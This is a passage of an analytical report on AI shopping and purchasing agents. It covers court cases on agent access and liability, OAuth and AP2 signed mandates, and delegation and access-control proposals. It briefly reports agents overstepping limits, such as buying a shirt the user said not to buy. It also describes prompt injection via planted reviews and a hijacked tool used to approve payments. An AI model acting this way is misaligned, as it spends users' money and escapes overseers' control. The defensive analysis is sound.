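The route of the data can't support the conclusion by itself, though. Suppose a criminal takes control of a stranger's laptop and uses it to log in to a bank. The criminal's own computer never contacts the bank, but we would still say that the criminal broke in, not the stranger. Comet's case is different because the customer installed the browser and asked for the task. The judges left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself.

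The judges also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling covers only access under the two hacking laws, on the evidence so far. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers wrongs like negligence. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

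### The failed rehearing and the remaining claims

On 18 August Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. Its best argument, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, concerns customers who don't name a shop. A customer may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through to the purchase. Amazon argued that such a customer never chose to visit its store, so Perplexity must be the one that entered.

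This argument exposes a gap in the August ruling, which describes a customer who directs the assistant to shop on Amazon. When the customer specifies less, Perplexity's software makes more of the decision. The court nevertheless refused on 10 September to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That refusal leaves the August ruling in place but does not mean that the judges considered every new argument wrong.

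The lawsuit continues. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on the temporary order, so Amazon can still try to prove both hacking claims in the district court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss.

Amazon has since amended its complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling will lose its main factual support. So far this is only Amazon's allegation. In September, Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store. The August ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can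 keep trying to block them by technical means.

Amazon may have a better chance under contract law than under hacking law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, on the federal hacking claim. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ. Amazon's position is a little different because its terms mainly bind its customers. To use those terms against Perplexity, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

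### The customer's choice of helper

People already use software to shop. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Password managers and tools for disabled users also act inside people's accounts. If a shop could block any of these tools just by objecting, customers would need to check every site's rules before choosing a browser.

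A veto would also let a shop keep out software that compares its prices with its rivals'. Perplexity argues that Amazon is worried about customers seeing fewer adverts, which Amazon disputes (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Both motives could be real. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature buys from other retailers' sites on behalf of Amazon's customers, so Amazon does not object to shopping agents as such.

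Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared a broad reading of the hacking law. EFF, which filed a brief with Mozilla and others, says that large companies too often use this law to bully newcomers that make useful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes a separate brief that the institute wrote with the American Civil Liberties Union. The groups objected to treating a dispute over a website's rules as hacking, so they did not have to show that Comet is safe or that Perplexity behaved well.

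### Amazon's interest in security and identification

An assistant in a shopping account can see past orders and addresses, read product reviews written by strangers, and spend money, so an instruction planted in a review could do real damage. Amazon has more than 300 million customers. Suppose one in a hundred used such an assistant, and each assistant encountered one planted instruction a year. If 0.2% of the attacks succeeded, the rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5 in one benchmark, there would be 6,000 successful attacks a year. At 8.5%, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier competition, there would be 255,000. Those tests involved other tasks, so the numbers only illustrate the scale. Amazon would have to deal with many of the complaints, although it had neither chosen nor tested the model.

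The strongest part of Amazon's case is its demand that Perplexity's agent identify itself. If a customer says "I never ordered this", it helps to know whether an agent placed the order, and Perplexity could supply that information in a line of text. But Amazon had said that it would use that line to block the agent, so Perplexity could not identify its agent and keep it working on Amazon. A signed mandate could prove that the customer had asked for the purchase, but Amazon could still refuse to serve the agent.

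Amazon also has an interest in setting its own terms, which courts normally respect. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his comments to McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer. Ordinary browsing becomes legally risky if websites can easily enforce every rule about how people visit them, but without that power, a company that has clearly refused access has little protection.

Hacking law still seems a poor way to resolve this. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that Amazon's terms already allow it to close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, and that nothing in the court record suggests it has done so to a Comet user. Closing accounts would lose Amazon customers. Suing Perplexity in federal court avoids most of that loss, but it means using a criminal statute to decide which browser a customer may use.

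### An agent on the provider's servers, or working for a company

The August ruling depends on details that a software company can change.

| Arrangement | Whose computer contacts the site | Likely result under the August reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on a shopper's laptop | The shopper's | The shopper accesses the site |
| An agent in a browser on its provider's servers | The provider's | Undecided, but the provider is at greater risk |
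| A company's own agent, using the company's account | The company's | The company accesses the site |
| A provider using a shopper's login to collect prices for itself | Either | The provider has a weak claim to be only the shopper's tool |

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, already works on its own virtual computer rather than the customer's. A customer could ask it for the same paper towels and get the same result, but its requests would not come from her laptop. If a court decided that OpenAI had accessed Amazon, it would then have to decide whether OpenAI had permission, and *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon on that question.

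The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents carry more legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, thinks a design is less likely to cause trouble under the hacking law if the customer's own device contacts the site. Developers may adopt such designs without making anyone safer. An agent on a customer's own computer may even be able to reach more of her files than one on a separate machine.

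Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was doing. As long as the agent does what the customer asked, its provider would share the customer's permission, wherever the software runs. The provider would lose that protection if it used the customer's login for a project of its own, such as building a price database. This is a better test than the location of a server, but it is hard to apply from outside. Amazon can see the agent's requests but not the customer's instruction, so it might need a lawsuit to find out whether they matched. An agent can also work for both parties at once, as when a customer asks for paper towels and the provider picks the shop that pays it a commission.

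The August ruling helps an organisation that deploys its own agent less than it helps Perplexity. Suppose an office runs a purchasing agent on its own servers and gives it the office's account with a supplier. The office is a "person" under the hacking law, and if the agent is a tool, the office is the one using it. If the supplier has told the office in writing to keep agents out, *Power Ventures* would support the supplier.

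The office could cite *Oracle v. Rimini Street* in its defence. In that 2018 Ninth Circuit case, a support company downloaded Oracle's files for Oracle's customers with automated tools that Oracle's terms banned. The court held that using a banned method to take data does not break California's hacking law if taking the data is generally permitted. The office might therefore defeat the hacking claim but still lose its account or be held liable for breach of contract.

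### Air Canada and its chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a company's responsibility for its chatbot's statement, rather than access to a computer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

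He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "remarkable". In February 2024 it decided that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

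The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A company is liable for this if it owes someone a duty of care, carelessly gives them false information, and they lose money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

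Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was not an AI agent, since it only gave advice and Moffatt bought the tickets himself. But a company that could not disown a chatbot's answer would probably find it even harder to disown an order its own agent placed.

### Workday and the employers that use its software

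*Mobley v. Workday* concerns when the software's supplier is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination by race, age and disability.

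American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their "agents". The word has its older legal meaning here, a person or company that acts for another, so the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Workday replied that it only supplies tools and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the same district court that heard Amazon's case, allowed Mobley's main claims to proceed. He had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional work to Workday, because its software rejected some candidates and recommended others. A spreadsheet supplier does not take over the employer's judgement in this way. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage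 even if nobody intended it.

In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the group could be very large. Her approval was preliminary, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once there is more evidence. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates or that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

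| Case | Legal question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Probably the customer, but the lawsuit continues |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Did the airline take reasonable care over what its chatbot told customers? | No, and it had to pay |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Can a software supplier be liable as the employers' agent? | Yes, if Mobley proves what he alleges |

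Workday, like Perplexity, argued that its customers were the ones acting. The argument worked for Perplexity but had a different result for Workday, largely because the laws differ. Liability under the hacking law depends on who entered a computer, and a court may find that only one party did. The discrimination laws expressly cover agents, so a court can hold the supplier responsible without excusing the employer.

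An employer therefore gains little by pointing out that its supplier's software rejected a candidate. It can negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to reimburse it for any damages, but the candidate could still sue the employer.

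## Signed mandates and limited access tokens: technical limits on delegated authority

Amazon cannot see what a customer has told Perplexity's assistant to do. Several technical schemes are meant to let companies in Amazon's position check whom an agent acts for and what it may do. The oldest, OAuth, already governs many connections between agents and other companies' services. Newer schemes record the agent separately from the person or organisation it acts for, tie each payment to a signed purchase limit, or allow permission to be withdrawn during a task.

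### Consent, scope, expiry and revocation

OAuth lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. Suppose an office wants its agent to order coffee from a supplier. The agent's software sends the office manager to the supplier's login page, which lists the permissions it requests, such as reading prices and placing orders. If she agrees, the supplier's authorisation server issues an access token whose scope is limited to those permissions, and the software attaches the token to later requests.

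Access tokens usually expire, often within hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The software may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the manager again. The agent's permission therefore doesn't end when an access token expires, and the manager has to revoke it at the supplier. Even then, some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires.

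A permission can remain valid after the user no longer wants the agent to act on it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using a permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid token but not the instruction, which stays inside the agent provider's systems.

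A token that permitted only searching would have prevented this purchase. But many scopes can't set finer limits. A scope called `orders.create`, for example, permits an order for one bag of coffee or a thousand. Since 2023 an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, has let a token carry details such as an amount and a payee, but it helps only if the supplier's server supports it.

Payment companies also offer spending caps. In a demonstration published by AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, a test seller tried to charge $50 to a payment token with a $25 limit, and the payment company Stripe rejected the charge. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet that gives an agent such a token or a one-time card and lets the user review each spending request. A cap limits the possible loss but does not show what the user agreed to buy.

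### Recording both the principal and the agent

If an agent uses the manager's token, the supplier's log may show only that the manager placed an order. Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, can record both the manager and the agent. The software sends the authorisation server a token for each, and the server returns a new token that names both.

| Field in the new token | Value | Purpose |
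|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Office manager | Names the principal |
| `act` | Purchasing agent | Names whoever is acting for her |
| `aud` | Coffee supplier | Names the service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `orders.create` | Limits what the agent can do |
| `exp` | 3 July, 15:00 | Ends the token's validity |

The supplier can then distinguish the agent's orders from the manager's own, and it can block the agent without locking her out.

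The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards, recommended this kind of explicit delegation in its October 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It wanted agents to have their own identities instead of impersonating their users. The foundation considered existing OAuth methods adequate for simple cases within one organisation's systems, but saw larger gaps where agents act across organisations, work unattended or pass work to other agents.

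Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare delivery prices. Token exchange can record this by nesting one `act` field inside another, so the token names the second agent, the first agent and the manager. But under the standard, a server considers only the manager and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information, so recording them does not by itself limit what the last one can do.

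Authority should narrow at every step. If *A*₀ is the set of things the manager may do, *A*₁ what she delegates to the first agent and *A*₂ what that agent passes on, then *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀. For example, the manager might have a budget of $10,000 and let the purchasing agent spend $500. The purchasing agent then cannot give a second agent permission to spend $1,000. It should not pass on the $500 either, because the second agent only needs to compare prices, which requires no spending. A server has to enforce these limits, because an agent under an attacker's influence might pass on all its authority.

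*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that OAuth handles chains of delegation badly. Each handover can require another token, and a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol also relies on OAuth, but not for every connection. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes the current rules as applying to servers that restrict access and are reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A server with public information can work without tokens, and one on the user's own computer normally takes its login details from that computer. This is probably why Ibrahim and Li write that the protocol "requires" OAuth 2.1 in one place and "recommends" it in another.

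The November 2025 revision required servers that used OAuth to reject any token issued for a different service, and barred them from forwarding the caller's token to another company. If the coffee supplier's server needed to book a courier, it had to get a separate token for the courier's system. Otherwise a token meant for one company could have given access to accounts at several. These rules applied only to servers that used OAuth, so a company still cannot assume that a server checks anyone's permission just because it follows the protocol.

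### The Agent Payments Protocol

Card payments usually rely on a person pressing "buy". In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which relies on signed mandates instead. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the original three mandates, which covered the user's request, the final basket and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026 and still current in August, has two kinds, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay.

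A mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed one approves a particular purchase. Each mandate carries a signature, which is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if someone alters the mandate after it is signed.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a purchase in the user's absence. For the office's coffee, they would go like this:

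1. The manager tells the agent what she wants. It drafts an open Checkout Mandate for 18 bags of a certain coffee from either of two roasters, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $400 on the office card.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows her both drafts. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates would also need the agent's private key. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens faced no such obstacle.
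3. The agent fills a basket at one roaster, which returns a signed checkout listing the items and the total.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the checkout.
5. The credential provider, which holds the card details, checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The roaster checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. Both return signed receipts.

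If the manager is available when the basket is ready, she can approve the closed mandates herself and the agent needs no open ones.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The user, or an approved agent provider | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | The user or approved provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
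| Open Payment | Limits on spending | The user, or an approved agent provider | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Closed Payment | The amount for one purchase and the hash of its checkout | The user or approved provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The same payment companies |

According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, the spending limits can include a total budget, permitted payees, a date range and a maximum number of repeat payments. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In AP2's sample, a mandate for a pair of trainers lasts one hour, and the agent signs the $199 purchase 19 seconds after the mandate is created.

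AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code must perform all the checks, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers. The specification does not cover how one agent passes a mandate to another, so an office whose purchasing agent buys through a second agent would need its own rules for that step.

The coffee buyer and supplier in the earlier example understood both the unit and the delivery date differently. These mandates would have caught the difference in units, because they identify products by catalogue number, and a bag and a crate would normally have different numbers. But version 0.2 defines only two limits for open Checkout Mandates, on merchants and on items. Without an added limit on delivery dates, the coffee could still arrive in July instead of March.

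AP2 also helps hide a buyer's maximum price from the seller. The budget is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate. However, AP2 allows a merchant to process its own payments, and a roaster that did so might learn how much more the office would have paid.

### What the mandates prove in a dispute

Suppose 18 crates arrive and the manager refuses to pay. An investigator would verify the signatures, recompute the checkout's hash and compare it with the one in the closed mandates, then confirm that the receipts refer to those mandates. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the manager approved and what each company received.

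If her open mandate permitted only bags, the roaster should have rejected the order. If it permitted crates, she approved them, perhaps because she missed an error in the agent's draft. In a dispute under ordinary OAuth, the roaster would have a valid token and the agent's provider would have a record of the conversation, but nothing would connect the two.

According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a threshold question in a dispute is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. When it was published, courts had not yet applied traditional agency law to autonomous AI. That law also recognises implied authority, as when someone asks for "my regular grocery order" and leaves the details to the agent. A mandate has to turn that request into a list of products, so it may exclude a sensible substitute or permit one the user would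 have refused.

The proof is weaker when an agent provider signs in the user's place, because the signature then shows only that the provider vouched for her consent. If the provider's system had misread "do not buy" in the shirt example and signed a mandate, the shop would have a valid document, and the user would again depend on the provider's records. AP2 does not settle who bears the loss in any of these cases. It supplies evidence to the card networks, which have their own liability rules.

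### Early use and the move to an industry body

Google has started to use AP2 in its Gemini app. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that Google announced the payments on 17 November for the United States. The app pays with tokenised cards, which replace the card number with a limited code. Google acknowledges that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Gemini has more than a billion monthly users, but that figure does not measure purchases through AP2.

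Few shops seem ready for such purchases. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol, which handles catalogues and baskets, and Google designed AP2 to fit the Universal Commerce Protocol. Only 26 sites had adopted that protocol by September (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). AP2 can work with other commerce protocols, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many shops are ready.

Google no longer controls the standard alone. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that in April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure login, and that Mastercard contributed a similar framework. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. A second group works on how users delegate to agents, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon.

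### Four tests before an action

AP2 checks purchases against fixed limits, but many other instructions are too vague to check this way. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, April 2026) proposes a more general limit called a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action must pass four tests to be included.

| Test | Question about a coffee order | What to do if the answer is unclear |
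|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Does "the usual 18" mean bags or crates? | Ask the manager |
| Evidence | Is this the supplier's current price list? | Get the latest one |
| Procedure | Has the agent checked the stock first, as the office requires? | Go back and check |
| Institutional authority | May this agent commit this much money? | Ask someone who may |

The remedies differ, but longer reasoning is not one of them. An agent with an outdated price list can still order at the wrong price, however long it reasons.

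In one example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The agent may hold a new domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. A hold is easy to undo, so the agent can secure the seat while it waits for approval.

Often nobody can be certain that all four tests pass. The probabilistic version therefore permits an action *a* only if

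P(all four tests pass) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the office sets the threshold at 90% for a small order and 99% for a large one. An agent that is 95% confident may place the small order but must ask about the large one.

Armesto and Kolb do not say how to choose the thresholds. One way is to compare the cost of asking with the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose a question takes $10 of the manager's time, a wrong order loses *L* dollars, and the agent's confidence that the order is right is *p*. Acting without asking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* < 10, or *p* > 1 − 10/*L*. The threshold is therefore 90% for a possible loss of $100 and 99% for $1,000. An agent that is 95% confident should act when the possible loss is $100, because the expected loss is $5, but ask when it is $1,000,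 because the expected loss is $50.

The required confidence applies to all four tests together. If the agent is 95% sure of each one and the tests are independent, its confidence in all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so it should ask about the small order too. To be 99% sure of all four, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. An office could make this easier by using ordinary code for the tests that need only arithmetic, such as whether an order is below a spending limit or how old a price list is.

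The proposal is a concept with no test results of its own. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops related software. They suggest testing the idea by changing one condition of a task at a time, such as the agent's role or the age of a document, and checking whether the agent still acts when it should not.

### Access rules that follow a chain of agents

Companies already have rules about which employees can open which files. Ibrahim and Li propose adding agents to these rules without rewriting them. An agent may open a file only if three conditions hold at that moment:

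- A chain of delegation leads to the agent from a person who may open the file.
- The agent is working in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to.
- The file is within what the person delegated.

In one example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the agent works in the engineering department's area. It can read a design document there because Bob can. When the hour ends, or someone removes the agent from that area, it loses access, even though Bob's permission has not changed. The delegation rule can also limit how many times agents pass the permission on, or require several people to approve the delegation.

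Ibrahim and Li prove that their method leaves employees' existing permissions intact, and they measured how much it slows down access checks in large artificial rule sets. These results do not show whether agents would cause fewer accidents. The method also assumes a central system that all parties trust. One company can provide that for its own files, but the office and the coffee supplier would have to agree on who runs it.

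### Permission that can change during a task

An agent can have permission when it starts a task but lose it before the action takes effect. This happens in the Gradient Institute's hypothetical example of a server purchase, where the agent checks its spending limit only at the start. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and checking the number again immediately before the action.

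In his example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, a checkpoint rejects it because its approval belongs to version 41. The agent must apply again under the new limit.

A system could reduce an agent's authority even if the agent has not changed. For example, if the agent's earlier tests assumed calm markets, they would be a poor guide to its behaviour in a crash. The system could then let the agent recommend trades but not make them by itself, and restore its authority once the evidence supported that again.

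In Shajari's test with a simulated broker, the prototype rejected outdated orders, reduced and restored authority, and ignored changes that did not matter. It covered only trading, and he did not test stronger protection against a limit that changes just as an order goes through. The method also works only if someone reports the change. Between companies, the checkpoint would ideally be on the supplier's server, which would need the buyer's current version number. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile offers a common format for one company to warn another that it should reduce or end someone's access, but both companies must use it.

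### A separate program that can refuse

All these schemes need a program outside the model that can block a request. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three arrangements on 36 invented attacks and eight legitimate requests. The attacks included changing a payment's recipient, exceeding a set amount, using an expired mandate and submitting the same approval twice.

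| Arrangement | Attacks that took effect | Legitimate requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No separate check | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Common checks in the software that runs the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| An independent control program, with a second check at payment | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The second arrangement could not detect changes made after its check and did not mark approvals as used. The third issued a single-use token for one exact payment, so a request failed if it was repeated or its recipient was changed. The tests used fixed cases without a live model, and the researchers expected perfect scores wherever a mechanism was compulsory. The zero result therefore shows that the mechanisms work as designed, but a real attacker could look for a case the designers had missed.

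### Valid signatures on bad decisions

A correct signature shows that someone granted authority, not that the decision was wise. The agents in Project Vend could have attached valid mandates to their illegal onion contract. Gong and colleagues make a similar point about blockchains, shared records that are very hard to alter. A blockchain can enforce a permission and show that a payment took place, but it cannot show that the company was right to give the permission or that the goods arrived.

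Signed limits may make a poor decision harder to reverse. If the manager approves "any coffee machine up to $3,000" and the agent buys a bad one for $2,990, the seller has strong evidence that she authorised the purchase. Without the mandate, she might have argued that she never agreed to that machine. The mandate would protect her if the agent had spent $3,500, so its value to her depends on how carefully she set the limits.

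### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

An agent with a limit of $500 per order can spend $5,000 by placing ten orders, each of which passes the check. Armesto and Kolb argue that a system has to test the whole sequence of actions as well as each step. In their example, someone may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. Arora and colleagues propose banning certain combinations of tools and requiring a check by a person or by ordinary code before a chain of tool calls changes anything.

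A total budget would stop the ten orders if one company could see them all. A supplier can count only its own sales, so an agent could buy the same coffee from two roasters without either noticing. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a rejection, but this relies on the agent to comply. The credential provider is better placed to enforce the rule because both payments would pass through its system.

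The combined risk of an agent's data permissions is harder to calculate than its total spending. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and email suppliers, and EchoLeak showed how an outsider can combine such abilities.

### Overconfident agents

The thresholds in a probabilistic envelope depend on the agent's confidence being calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95%. Suppose it is right only 85% of the time. On 1,000 small orders with a possible loss of $100 each, the office expects 50 mistakes and a loss of $5,000, but it gets 150 mistakes and loses $15,000. Asking the manager about every order would have cost $10,000, so the office would have been better off giving the agent no autonomy.

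High confidence thresholds are the hardest to verify. To be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below 1%, an office would need about 300 orders in a row without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 20 large orders a year, that would take 15 years, and the office would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Prompt injection can also cause an agent to report high confidence in a wrong decision. A fixed spending limit in code is cruder than a probability threshold, but it does not depend on the agent's confidence estimate.

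### Too many approval requests

An agent that asks whenever it is unsure protects the office only if someone reads the questions. Cigna's bulk refusals showed that people can sign decisions without reviewing them. Suppose an agent sends a manager 200 requests a week, two of which contain a mistake. Reading them at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. If she approves them all unread, she is right 99% of the time and sees little reason day to day to slow down.

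Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how many of an agent's questions needed a person and how many unauthorised actions it took without asking. The two figures should be read together, because an agent can improve the first by asking less often and the second by asking more often. If the office lets the agent handle 180 routine orders and both mistakes are among the other 20, the manager can find them in 40 minutes, but she would not notice a mistake among the 180 until the coffee was delivered.

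She could also approve a rule instead of individual orders, such as one that allows spending up to $400 a month at two named roasters. She would then make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones, but a mistake in the rule would recur every month until someone noticed it.

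## Government guidance and law on agents that cross organisations

Signed mandates and narrow tokens help only if companies choose to use them. In 2026 several governments published voluntary advice on deploying agents, and the European Union and Colorado rewrote laws that cover only a few kinds of automated decision. The laws' most relevant duties for organisations that deploy agents do not start until 2027 or later.

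### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance has no legal force. It is for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, with separate advice for those that develop, sell or operate agents.

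The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

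The same document recommends that several agents and a person jointly approve high-stakes actions, which is odd given its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies probably expect some readers to use agents for riskier tasks than the document recommends, since it notes that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

They treat other organisations' agents mainly as a supply-chain risk. They advise companies to keep a register of trusted agents and components, refuse access to any agent not on it, and check where each component comes from. In one hypothetical example, a company gives its procurement agent wide access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs record these actions under the trusted agent's name, so they look normal. A register suits a company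 with a stable group of suppliers, but a shop serving strangers' shopping agents could not list them all in advance.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore launched a broader guide, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

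The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that an organisation remains legally accountable for its agents' actions either way. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the May version added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies and people's tendency to trust automated output.

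Singapore leaves more to the organisation's judgement than the Five Eyes agencies do. A bank could probably follow Singapore's framework and still let an agent handle sensitive work within firm limits, whereas the Five Eyes guidance advises against using an agent for such work.

### The Gradient Institute's report

The Australian government funded the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, but under its disclaimer the report does not commit the government to anything. It is for policymakers, researchers, standards bodies and organisations that deploy agents. It describes possible controls for each failure but leaves the choice to the organisation, and it makes no policy recommendations. It discusses agents with different owners more than the other two documents do.

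| | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore's framework | Gradient report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary advice from six agencies | Voluntary framework from a government authority | Commissioned research, not government policy |
| Intended readers | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Organisations deploying agents in Singapore | Deploying organisations, policymakers and researchers |
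| Main advice | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, with minimal access | Limit risks and make people accountable | Work out which controls are within reach, then decide whether to deploy |
| Other organisations' agents | Admit only those on a trusted register | Remain accountable for agents bought from others | Rely on shared rules, or treat unknown agents with distrust |

### Which controls a company can apply by itself

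Reid and colleagues mainly argue that an organisation deploying agents controls less as they move from its own systems to a network with shared rules, and less still on an open network. They distinguish controls that prevent a failure from those that limit its consequences. Both kinds depend on what they call foundational controls, such as logs and a way to identify each agent. Within one company, the same management can put all these controls in place.

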